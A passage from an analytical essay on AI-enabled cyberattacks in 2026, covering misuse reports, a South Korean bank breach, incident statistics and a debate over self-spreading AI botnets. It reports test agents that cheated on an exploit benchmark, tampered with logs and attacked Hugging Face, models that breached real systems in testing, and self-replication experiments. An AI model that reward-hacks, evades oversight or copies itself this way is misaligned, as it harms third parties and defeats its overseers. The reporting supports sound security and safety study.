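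Two other cases reported by Google come closer to being new. APT45, a group analysts link to North Korea, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to study known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY sent descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini, which replied with the taps and swipes to make next. This let the program handle screens its developers hadn't anticipated, which would be hard to do with ordinary code. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, so the case is better evidence of an unusual technique than of harm.

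Anthropic continued to publish on misuse in 2026, including a September report on criminals. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published in June, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of real cases using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They concluded that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques no longer reliably showed how dangerous the attacker was. If a model can supply the techniques, a defender who sees an expert method can't assume that an expert is behind it.

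### The South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. The security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign to servers that the attacker had left open to the internet, and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the servers held the attacker's settings and the histories of sessions with AI models.

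The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free AI agent for penetration testing that a Chinese security engineer had released that year. ARTEX runs on an outside model, and the attacker mostly used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker used ARTEX to search the companies' systems for weaknesses and break in. The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and had it write a résumé for a security researcher, which gave an age of 26 and a city in southern China. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own, but a man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report denied knowing anything about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

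This is much better evidence than outsiders had for GTG-1002. CrowdStrike sells security, so it benefits when people are alarmed, but it recovered the attacker's prompts without depending on an AI company's account. The victims and the government confirmed the damage separately. Shinhan Bank, which had no reason to invent a breach, disclosed that the attack had exposed the data of about 25,000 customers.

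The size of the campaign is less certain. South Korea's financial regulator counted 16 companies and about 100,000 personal records affected by suspected AI attacks, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations this attacker reached. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, as Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Some of the breaches were small, such as the one at KB Kookmin Bank, which lost the details of 119 customers.

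When a reporter asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said "All of it" (Moon, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, 2026). In the same interview, he blamed poor basic security for the attacker's success. The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a service that loan brokers used to check applications, and did not touch the core banking systems. One method was SQL injection, a technique hackers have known since the 1990s that inserts database commands into a website's input. By 8 October, the regulator had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies it reviewed (23%).

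A competent criminal could therefore have carried out these attacks without AI, but it is less clear whether this one could have. Free programs that automate SQL injection have existed for many years, so even a beginner in 2020 would have had some help. But those programs don't choose targets, move from one weakness to the next or recover when something fails. Someone who left servers open and typed personal details into an AI session on one of them probably couldn't have broken into several financial companies within a few weeks without AI. Although the techniques were old, this attacker probably depended on AI for nearly all of what the attacks achieved.

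Using AI did not give the attacker good judgement about staying hidden. News of the breaches came out on 30 September, and within a week CrowdStrike had published the attacker's probable home town. Meyers nevertheless told the Post that "anyone can be a super-hacker now", which is an exaggeration if being a super-hacker includes getting away with the crime and finding a buyer for the data.

The case also shows that one AI company can do little alone. According to the Post, the attacker also used free Chinese models because Claude generally refuses to take illegal actions. Meyers described the models as interchangeable. Even if Anthropic reported its records honestly, they would have covered only part of this attack.

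### Black October

By the end of October, some in the security industry were calling the month "Black October". *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) describes a mixture of incidents under that name. Some were high-speed attacks by criminals using AI. Others came from plain human error, or from AI companies' and testers' own agents straying onto the internet. Whether AI was essential has to be judged case by case.

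| Incident | What AI reportedly did | Who said so | Feasible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches at about 100 companies, including Deere and Cummins | Agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites | Security researchers, to Reuters | Yes, with far more labour |
| Attacks through two flaws in PHP | Helped researchers find the flaws | The researchers | Yes, once the flaws were public |
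| Theft from users of OpenCode, a coding platform | A model attacked the platform for 48 hours | OpenCode's founder | Probably |
| Data compromise on Canadian government networks | Unclear, though AI tools were apparently involved | Canada's prime minister | Unknown |

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and people had missed both flaws for about ten years. AI may well have made the whole episode happen sooner, but its only proven contribution was to the researchers' work, and attackers could have exploited the published flaws with or without it. CISA had seen no exploitation on 21 October. Five days later it listed the flaws as under attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that defence had not sped up to match, though AI might eventually install fixes automatically.

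Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps companies respond to cyberattacks, reached full capacity on 29 October and began turning victims away, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Its callers included a US company hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses. This suggests that many serious attacks happened at once, but it can't show how many of the attackers used AI or would have failed without it.

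Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) concluded that AI had sped up these threats but had not created them. In November the NCSC likewise reported no new kinds of weakness. The practitioners who dismissed GTG-1002 as unoriginal have therefore been mostly right about the techniques used in the attacks that followed.

The attack on 1,200 websites shows why originality may be the wrong thing to look for. It began on 25 September and ran for a few weeks. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker had no more work to do after starting the agents. The AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per website and $50 per successful breach. At the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for a Google specialist, $50 would buy about twelve minutes of work. A person spending one hour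 on each website would have needed 30 working weeks.

These figures don't include the hacker's own time in preparing the attack, and a breach can mean anything from a minor foothold to the loss of a whole customer database. About 92% of the websites kept the agents out, so a practitioner can fairly say that ordinary defences worked at more than 1,100 websites. But at $4 per failed attempt, an attacker can afford many failures, and can try the same websites again when a better model comes out.

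## What incident data and criminal forums show

Single cases can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are, or whether they add to the damage criminals would have done anyway. To find out, security practitioners turn to large collections of investigated break-ins, the evidence they trust most. In 2026, analysts concluded from both of the main annual collections that AI had not changed ordinary attacks much so far. But neither collection includes cases from after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

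### Two collections of break-ins

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident-response firms, supplied anonymised cases from the year to 31 October 2025. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, which Google owns, draws only on the company's own investigations, more than 500,000 hours of them in 2025. Mandiant's clients can pay for expert help, so firms like the haulage company are probably rare among them.

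Attackers got in by very similar means in the two samples. Exploits were the most common, at 31% of Verizon's breaches and 32% of Mandiant's cases. Stolen passwords accounted for 13% of Verizon's breaches and, according to SecurityWeek, 9% of Mandiant's cases. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into granting access, reached 11% of Mandiant's cases, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6%.

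Verizon's figure for exploits had risen from 20% in a single year and passed the figure for stolen passwords for the first time. AI is unlikely to explain the rise because, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) pointed out, the cases predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw hunting. Verizon mostly blamed the growing number of flaws that organisations had to fix. It had also begun collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns, which may have pushed the share up because one campaign can reach hundreds of victims through a single flaw. Attackers were not relying on new flaws either, since about 80% of the known flaws that they tried to exploit almost every day had been public since before 2024.

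How soon attackers exploit a flaw is harder to measure. *M-Trends 2026* estimated the mean time to exploit at −7 days (Kutscher, 2026), which means that on average attackers struck a week before the fix came out. This mean is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up attacks on flaws that already have a fix, because a few early attacks can shift it so much. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is −7 days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after the fix. If AI cut the five days to one, the mean would move only to −10.6 days, and a single long-hidden zero-day could shift it as much. Real attackers use zero-days more often than in this example, since CrowdStrike reported that they exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure.

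### AI's share

Neither company's main findings include a percentage of breaches that involved AI. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because the vast majority still came from human and systemic failures. This is a demanding test because a breach can involve both AI and human failure. If a gang uses an agent to get in through a device that nobody had updated, the missing update is still a cause, even if the agent saved the gang a week's work.

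Verizon asked Anthropic for data, and Guru and colleagues helped supply records on 793 attackers whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker had sought AI's help with about 15 techniques. Verizon counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed had one known example or none. Attackers were mostly using AI for things defenders already knew how to detect. The comparison could not have revealed an entirely new technique, because Verizon sorted everything using a catalogue of existing ones.

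Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of getting in, yet its share of the breaches in Verizon's data had barely changed in years. Verizon thought AI might not be raising attackers' success rate against organisations. Criminals may have replaced emails they wrote themselves with generated ones and fooled about as many people. If so, a technology can spread widely among attackers without changing the breach figures.

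Verizon's press release made stronger claims about AI than the report it publicized. The release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that AI was shrinking the time defenders had "from months to mere hours". It also said that nearly a third of breaches started with exploits "in an AI world". CGTN (2026) repeated that phrase, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that AI caused the breaches. In the report, Verizon's analysts wrote that AI's main effect was to automate and scale up familiar techniques, and that this assessment might be obsolete by the time they published it.

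### What criminals tell each other

Breach investigators mostly see what attackers did to their victims. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what criminals say among themselves. They searched a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely.

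Most of the threads had little to do with using AI to hack. The researchers used a language model to find discussions of AI-assisted coding or hacking. It selected 2,603 threads, about a fifth of which were irrelevant. That leaves roughly 2,100 relevant threads in three years, unless the model missed many others.

Sellers often advertised "Dark AI", meaning chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards or retrained for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these products to learn hacking or write working tools. People claiming to be the developers of one much-publicised product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, which anyone could imitate with a well-known trick.

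The researchers' explanation is more about how cybercrime works than about AI. Beginners already had ready-made scripts, which were more useful to them than AI-generated code they couldn't check. Experienced programmers saved some time with ordinary chatbots, mostly on routine programming. AI did catch on among people running spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, who had always depended on volume. AI companies' safeguards also hindered forum members, who complained after late 2024 that ways around them were hard to find and rarely worked for more than a week.

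Collier presented these findings at a London conference where Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, also spoke, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. Beaumont described a model completing the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company. Collier's findings about how criminals use AI are compatible with Beaumont's account of what a model can do.

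Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, reading another 575 threads. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate programmers had. They still used it mainly for ordinary software, and many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers saw no evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026.

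Anyone can join these forums, so the study is weak evidence about spies or gangs that talk in private. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had been transforming crime elsewhere, people would have started selling AI tools and services on the forums. This reply is weaker for AI than for earlier criminal products. A would-be extortionist has to buy ransomware from a criminal, but AI companies sell capable agents to everybody, and forum members who asked for custom bots were generally told to use the mainstream products. The shortage of boasting and tutorials is harder to explain away. Members shared a guide to making e-books with ChatGPT, so if they had found a reliable way to break into companies with it, somebody would probably have shared that too.

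Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, found that AI could even make attackers less effective. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported her talk in Dublin on 11 November. One group, TA4903, used to send convincing emails that impersonated US government bodies. After it adopted AI, its messages often didn't match their subject lines or attachments, and some were blank. In August, attackers used language models to write exploits for a chain of three browser flaws, using the notes that came with the fixes. The exploits often malfunctioned and made so much noise that defenders could easily spot them.

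Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Her examples are real, but they come from a biased sample, because defenders recognise AI most easily when it goes wrong, while a flawless AI-written email looks like any other. The browser attacks also support part of the safety researchers' case, since attackers were already using AI to turn published fixes into exploits, though badly.

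### The 80% claim

Practitioners had a particular reason to distrust large numbers about AI. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (April 2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. They had collected 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them to "AI-enabled" attackers. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company.

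The figure of 2,272 equals the total number of attacks the paper lists for eight gangs. If the paper labelled a gang as a user of AI, it counted all of that gang's attacks. Some of the labels were based on very little evidence. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cited an article warning that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the period in question. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

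One of the eight gangs, FunkSec, probably did use generative AI to help write its ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*. Counting only FunkSec's 74 attacks would have made the paper's headline figure 2.6%. The true share could be higher, because other gangs may have used AI unnoticed, but the paper gives no way to estimate it.

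Later in 2025, practitioners sharply criticised MIT Sloan's ransomware paper. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on Chinese spies, wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He added that incident responders kept seeing attackers get in by the same old methods. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said the paper's methods had made him laugh, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

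Sceptics used the episode to question other claims. In *The AI Threat Narrative Is Outrunning Reality*, published on a security training company's website, Kogan cited it to argue that when experienced defenders laugh instead of panicking, there is usually no real threat. Infosecurity Magazine's article discussed Anthropic's spying report alongside the MIT paper and advised security teams to concentrate on proven threats. Pairing the two was unfair to Anthropic, which had watched attackers use its model, whereas the MIT paper had inferred AI use from gangs' names. But outsiders couldn't check either claim, and MIT, a respected institution, had just put its name to a bad one.

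### Were attackers speeding up anyway?

Hutchins agrees that attackers are getting faster, but in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), published on his website in September 2026, he argued that there was little evidence AI was the reason. He relied on CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, the time criminals take to move from the first machine they enter to another, or to gain greater privileges. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, according to IT Security Guru (2026), and CrowdStrike (2026) linked the fall to AI. But breakout times had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022.

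Hutchins thinks gangs could have automated this stage years ago with a simple script, but that most didn't bother because they were already winning. Mandiant's cases include a much larger speedup that seems to have an ordinary cause. In 2022, the gang that first broke in typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second gang. By 2025, the handover took 22 seconds. Mandiant thinks gangs now work together more closely, with the first often installing the second's software during the break-in.

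A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, endorses Hutchins's defensive advice but disputes his dates. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, went into public preview on 29 June 2021, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 model that November. If attackers had AI for most of the period CrowdStrike's figures cover, the figures include hardly any data from before attackers had AI to compare with the later data.

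The dates are right, but they don't weaken Hutchins's argument much. Copilot in 2021 suggested code to programmers and could not navigate an unfamiliar network, so it is unlikely to have made break-ins much faster. A bigger weakness in the argument is that a trend can begin without AI and continue because of it. Gangs might have run out of easy improvements by 2024 and then found new ones with AI, and five yearly averages can't rule that out.

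flyingpenguin also accuses Hutchins of picking the numbers he likes, because he accepted CrowdStrike's breakout times but was unconvinced by its report of an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries. There is a good reason to treat the two differently. Investigators can work out a breakout time from the times of events on a network, while "AI-enabled" is a label for the attacker. If CrowdStrike counted every operation by any group it had seen using AI, its 89% has the same fault as the MIT paper's 80%.

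The blog post is more persuasive about what Hutchins left out. He called AI-automated attacks extremely rare based on his own view into criminals' systems, which nobody else can check. He didn't mention an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI models to breach at least fourteen companies, although researchers had published the session logs in June. He also estimated from AISI's test of Mythos Preview that a successful AI attack would cost $8,000 to $42,000, but criminals couldn't buy that model. The agents that attacked 1,200 websites starting in late September cost about $50 per breach, though many of those breaches were probably far shallower than the full takeover in AISI's test.

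### From "not seen" to "not happening"

Security practitioners' most persuasive argument is that they investigate break-ins every day and rarely find that the attackers used AI. The strength of this argument depends on whether investigators would notice if AI had been used.

Victims often wouldn't know that an attacker had used AI, because they can rarely tell from their logs whether they are seeing a model or a person. Verizon went to Anthropic partly because it wondered whether an organisation could see attackers' use of AI at all, but Anthropic's records cover only the people it caught.

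The annual reports also lag behind AI progress. The midpoint of Verizon's reporting year was the start of May 2025, 19 months before December 2026. Over 19 months, METR's time horizon would have grown about sevenfold if it doubled every seven months, as it used to, and almost fortyfold at the recent pace of every 3.6 months. Verizon's figures therefore describe attackers who had much weaker tools than attackers have now. A practitioner who cites them against a forecast for 2027 assumes that better tools have made little difference, which is the point in dispute.

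Quiet intrusions take even longer to appear in incident data. In Mandiant's cases, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, but for spies the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time investigators arrive, the record of how the intruder got in is gone. These figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

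Ransomware is different because the attackers want the victim to know. They announced themselves in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, and a company with encrypted files will notice even without a note. If AI had multiplied ransomware attacks tenfold in 2025, investigators would have seen the extra victims, whether or not they recognised the cause. So the practitioners' inference is sound, as far as the data goes, for crimes that victims notice, though a lack of sightings proves very little about espionage.

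### Figures that would have to move

The next annual reports could settle part of the argument, but only if people decide beforehand what would count as a change. A rise alone is not enough, because several figures were already changing quickly before the latest models arrived. In Verizon's previous report, 20 breaches began with an exploit for every 80 that began some other way, and a year later there were 36 for every 80. If that ratio grew by the same factor again, exploits would reach 45% of breaches even without any additional effect from AI. If exploit-based breaches tripled while the rest stayed level, the share would be 57%.

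The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but each lies beyond what recent trends or chance would easily produce.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change that would suggest something new |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that begin with an exploit (Verizon) | 31% | Above 55%, since recent growth alone would give 45% |
| Average breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | Below 10 minutes, since another fall like the last would give 18 |
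| Rare techniques among those attackers used AI for (Verizon) | Under 2.5% | Above 5% |
| Attackers whom Anthropic rated a high or critical risk (Verizon) | Fewer than 8 of 793 | At least 16 in a group of the same size |

The first two measures could also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the 22-second handover shows. The last two depend on whom Anthropic catches and how it rates them. A more direct measure would be the share of attackers' servers recovered by investigators that contain histories of AI sessions, like the ones CrowdStrike found in the South Korean case. If that share rose from one server in twenty to one in two, practitioners would have evidence of the kind they already trust. To show extra harm as well as use, the number of victims would also have to rise in a population that stays the same from year to year, such as one insurer's customers. Verizon's total wouldn't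 work because it grows whenever more contributors join.

If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, its next report will appear around May 2027 and cover incidents only up to 31 October 2026, so it will miss some of the autumn's attacks. Mandiant's next report should cover all of 2026, but will omit many of the year's stealthiest intrusions.

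## The dispute over a self-spreading AI botnet

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned of an internet-wide botnet within six to twelve months, a period that ends between March and September 2027. Annual incident reports will arrive too late to help settle the dispute. Verizon, for example, probably won't publish figures for the whole period until about May 2028. The two sides have therefore had to argue from one serious incident, a few smaller ones and a handful of laboratory experiments.

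### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, looked for a way to cheat. METR later investigated with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

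The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, though earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents. The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

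The agents' hacking isn't surprising, since this was a hacking test. Sabin noted that OpenAI had also turned off its safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous activity. Developers do this to measure what the underlying model can do. The incident is therefore poor evidence about what OpenAI's public products would do for a customer, but better evidence about a model that an attacker has downloaded and can run without classifiers.

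Hundreds of agents cooperated for days against a target nobody had given them. But they were running models that existed only on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop all of them by ending the test. The outside investigation covered only the dates OpenAI chose, 7 to 13 July, and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

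Anthropic had similar trouble when three of its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, Common Dreams reported. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The incident was mainly due to human error, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited a zero-day vulnerability to get online.

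An Anthropic experiment from August comes closer to a self-spreading botnet. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that researchers gave three copies of Claude conflicting goals for a shared program, and the copies used self-replicating malware against one another. The malware replicated without spreading the model.

### Amodei's warning

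In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for alarm. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of agents at Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. He thought a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months agents like these could build a lasting botnet that controlled "the entire internet", and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

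This is a weaker claim than many of the headlines suggested. Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do if AI abilities kept growing and companies failed to correct the behaviour, but he did not predict that it would happen. The drawback of this wording is that he wouldn't be proved wrong if September 2027 passed without incident.

His damage figure of $200 billion also seems low for the loss of the entire internet, so he may have meant something well short of total control, despite his wording. An attack that did that much damage would still be the worst cyberattack in history by a wide margin, at about twenty times the cost of NotPetya.

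### Practitioners' objections

Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, objected that the best models are too big to escape. He was responding not to Amodei but to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, who had told CBS News that nobody could unplug a frontier model once a company had deployed it, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. According to Johnson, Tait replied that such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and essentially exist only in data centres. Tait put the chance of Anthropic's most capable models running in the wild at zero.

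A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer must hold in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A hijacked laptop doesn't have enough of that memory for a leading model. "Zero" is still an overstatement, because people rent data-centre machines every day and criminals steal their accounts. More importantly, Tait was talking about the most capable models, and a botnet might work with a much smaller one.

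Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. He told Sabin this was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet is cheap to run because it needs little beyond the hijacked devices. With a swarm, the company that sells a commercial model can watch the activity and cut it off, and if the attacker uses an open model instead, somebody has to pay for the computing.

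Attackers had already found ways around the controls imposed by commercial AI providers. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*, passed on a summary of Anthropic's September findings, which included surveillance systems that kept running locally after their operators lost access to the model.

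The part of the argument about cost held up better in September. The agents that attacked 1,200 websites that autumn cost about $4 per site. At that price, attacking two million devices would cost $8 million. A government could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a criminal gang when ordinary botnets cost far less.

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, objected that the internet is too varied for anyone to take over. It runs on many separate networks and technologies, and an attack that works on one may fail on another. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. The phrase could mean anything from controlling a few million household devices to controlling banks and power stations.

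Some practitioners thought a swarm could do enormous harm without taking over much of the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. This is a serious point about damage, but it does not refute Dhamani's point about the whole internet.

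Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, had a broader objection. In an essay that Johnson quoted, he complained that Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would exploit so many machines, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. He said the warning "assumes no monitoring". He also criticised heads of AI companies for presenting rogue behaviour as inevitable while disclosing little about it.

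Defenders do shut botnets down. On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation together took down Glassworm, which spread itself by infecting programmers' tools, according to Zero Hunt's *Glassworm Takedown*. The case supports Martin's view that defenders can act, but it is less reassuring about their speed, because Glassworm had been active for over a year before the takedown.

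Claims about breaking the internet also have a long history. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take the internet down in 30 minutes. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) judges their claim partly real and partly bravado, but argues that AI increasingly lets people without L0pht's skill do that kind of damage.

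### Palisade's replication tests

Researchers were testing whether AI could copy itself well before Amodei's essay. An earlier AISI study, RepliBench, divided the problem into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks. None posed a credible threat of self-replication at that point, but they succeeded at many of the steps involved.

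Palisade Research, a safety group in California, published a more direct test on 7 May 2026. Each model had to break into a computer, install a working AI model on it and start that copy so it could attack the next machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, while Anthropic's flagship model from a year earlier succeeded in about 6%, according to Live in the Future. In one run, an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba moved between machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country.

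Euronews (2026) reported that the researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers. According to Live in the Future, they also told the agents to replicate, let them run commands without human review and chose targets that already had suitable chips. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He still considered the research valuable.

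The 81% success rate covers only the first jump, which Claude made. Claude's weights aren't public, so Palisade asked it to install Qwen, a weaker model that then handled the later jumps, according to The Slop. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its attempts to copy itself. If that rate held for every later jump, the chance of Claude starting a chain and Qwen extending it through three more machines without a failure would be 0.81 × 0.33³, or about 3%.

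However, a worm can grow without an unbroken chain, as long as each copy produces more than one new copy on average. At a 33% success rate, a copy that attacks four machines produces about 1.3 others, which is enough for growth if nobody removes them. The 33% is the more worrying of Palisade's two figures because it is for a model that anyone can download and that actually copied itself.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that outside experts were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about AI escaping human control. But Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

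### A worm that uses its victims' computers

In the argument about cost, Lee assumed that attackers have to pay for computing. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a group mainly at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Cambridge, built an experimental worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, so the attacker doesn't pay for that computing. It spread through a test network of Linux and Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. The worm generated a separate attack for each machine, so no single fix would be enough to stop it, whereas a traditional worm such as WannaCry relies on particular flaws and stops spreading once those are fixed.

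Anthropic responded to the sceptics on 12 October. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could run on cheap household devices. They reported that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the steps for replication, but made mistakes when combining them.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the three main results. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second. GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model, completed the whole copying cycle on an isolated network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials.

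No experiment combined all the abilities that a household botnet would need.

| Test | Who or what did the installing | Model installed | Result | Help it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, best result | Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% of attempts | Planted flaws, suitable chips |
| Palisade, true self-copying | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% of attempts | Planted flaws, suitable chips |
| Anthropic, simulated devices | GLM-5.2 | A model with 8 billion parameters | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials | No login needed; GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server |
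| Anthropic, real TV boxes | The researchers | A model with 26 billion parameters | 0.39 tokens per second | No break-in needed |

GLM-5.2 could direct the spread but was too large to run on the devices. The 26-billion-parameter model could run on real devices, but people had installed it on them. Zhou and Freeman called their simulated result an upper bound on what would happen in practice. They roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

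### How much computing a million TV boxes provide

At 0.39 tokens per second, fifteen TV boxes would take nearly half an hour to write a 500-word answer. They would need 74 days to write 2.5 million tokens, the amount AISI allows a model for each attempt in its standard hacking tests. That somewhat overstates the time, because many of AISI's tokens are text the model only reads, which goes faster. But a botnet like this would still be extremely slow, and Zhou and Freeman themselves expected it to take days to double in size.

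An attacker could compensate by using more devices. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the researchers' estimate based on Kimwolf, a botnet that controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The researchers estimate that these copies would together generate 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 data-centre AI chips. At the speed measured in the experiment, they would generate only 52,000 tokens per second, about as much as 26 chips.

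A few dozen chips is far fewer than AI companies own, so Tait is right that such a botnet could not run anything like their best models. The chips would still be useful to someone who paid nothing for them.

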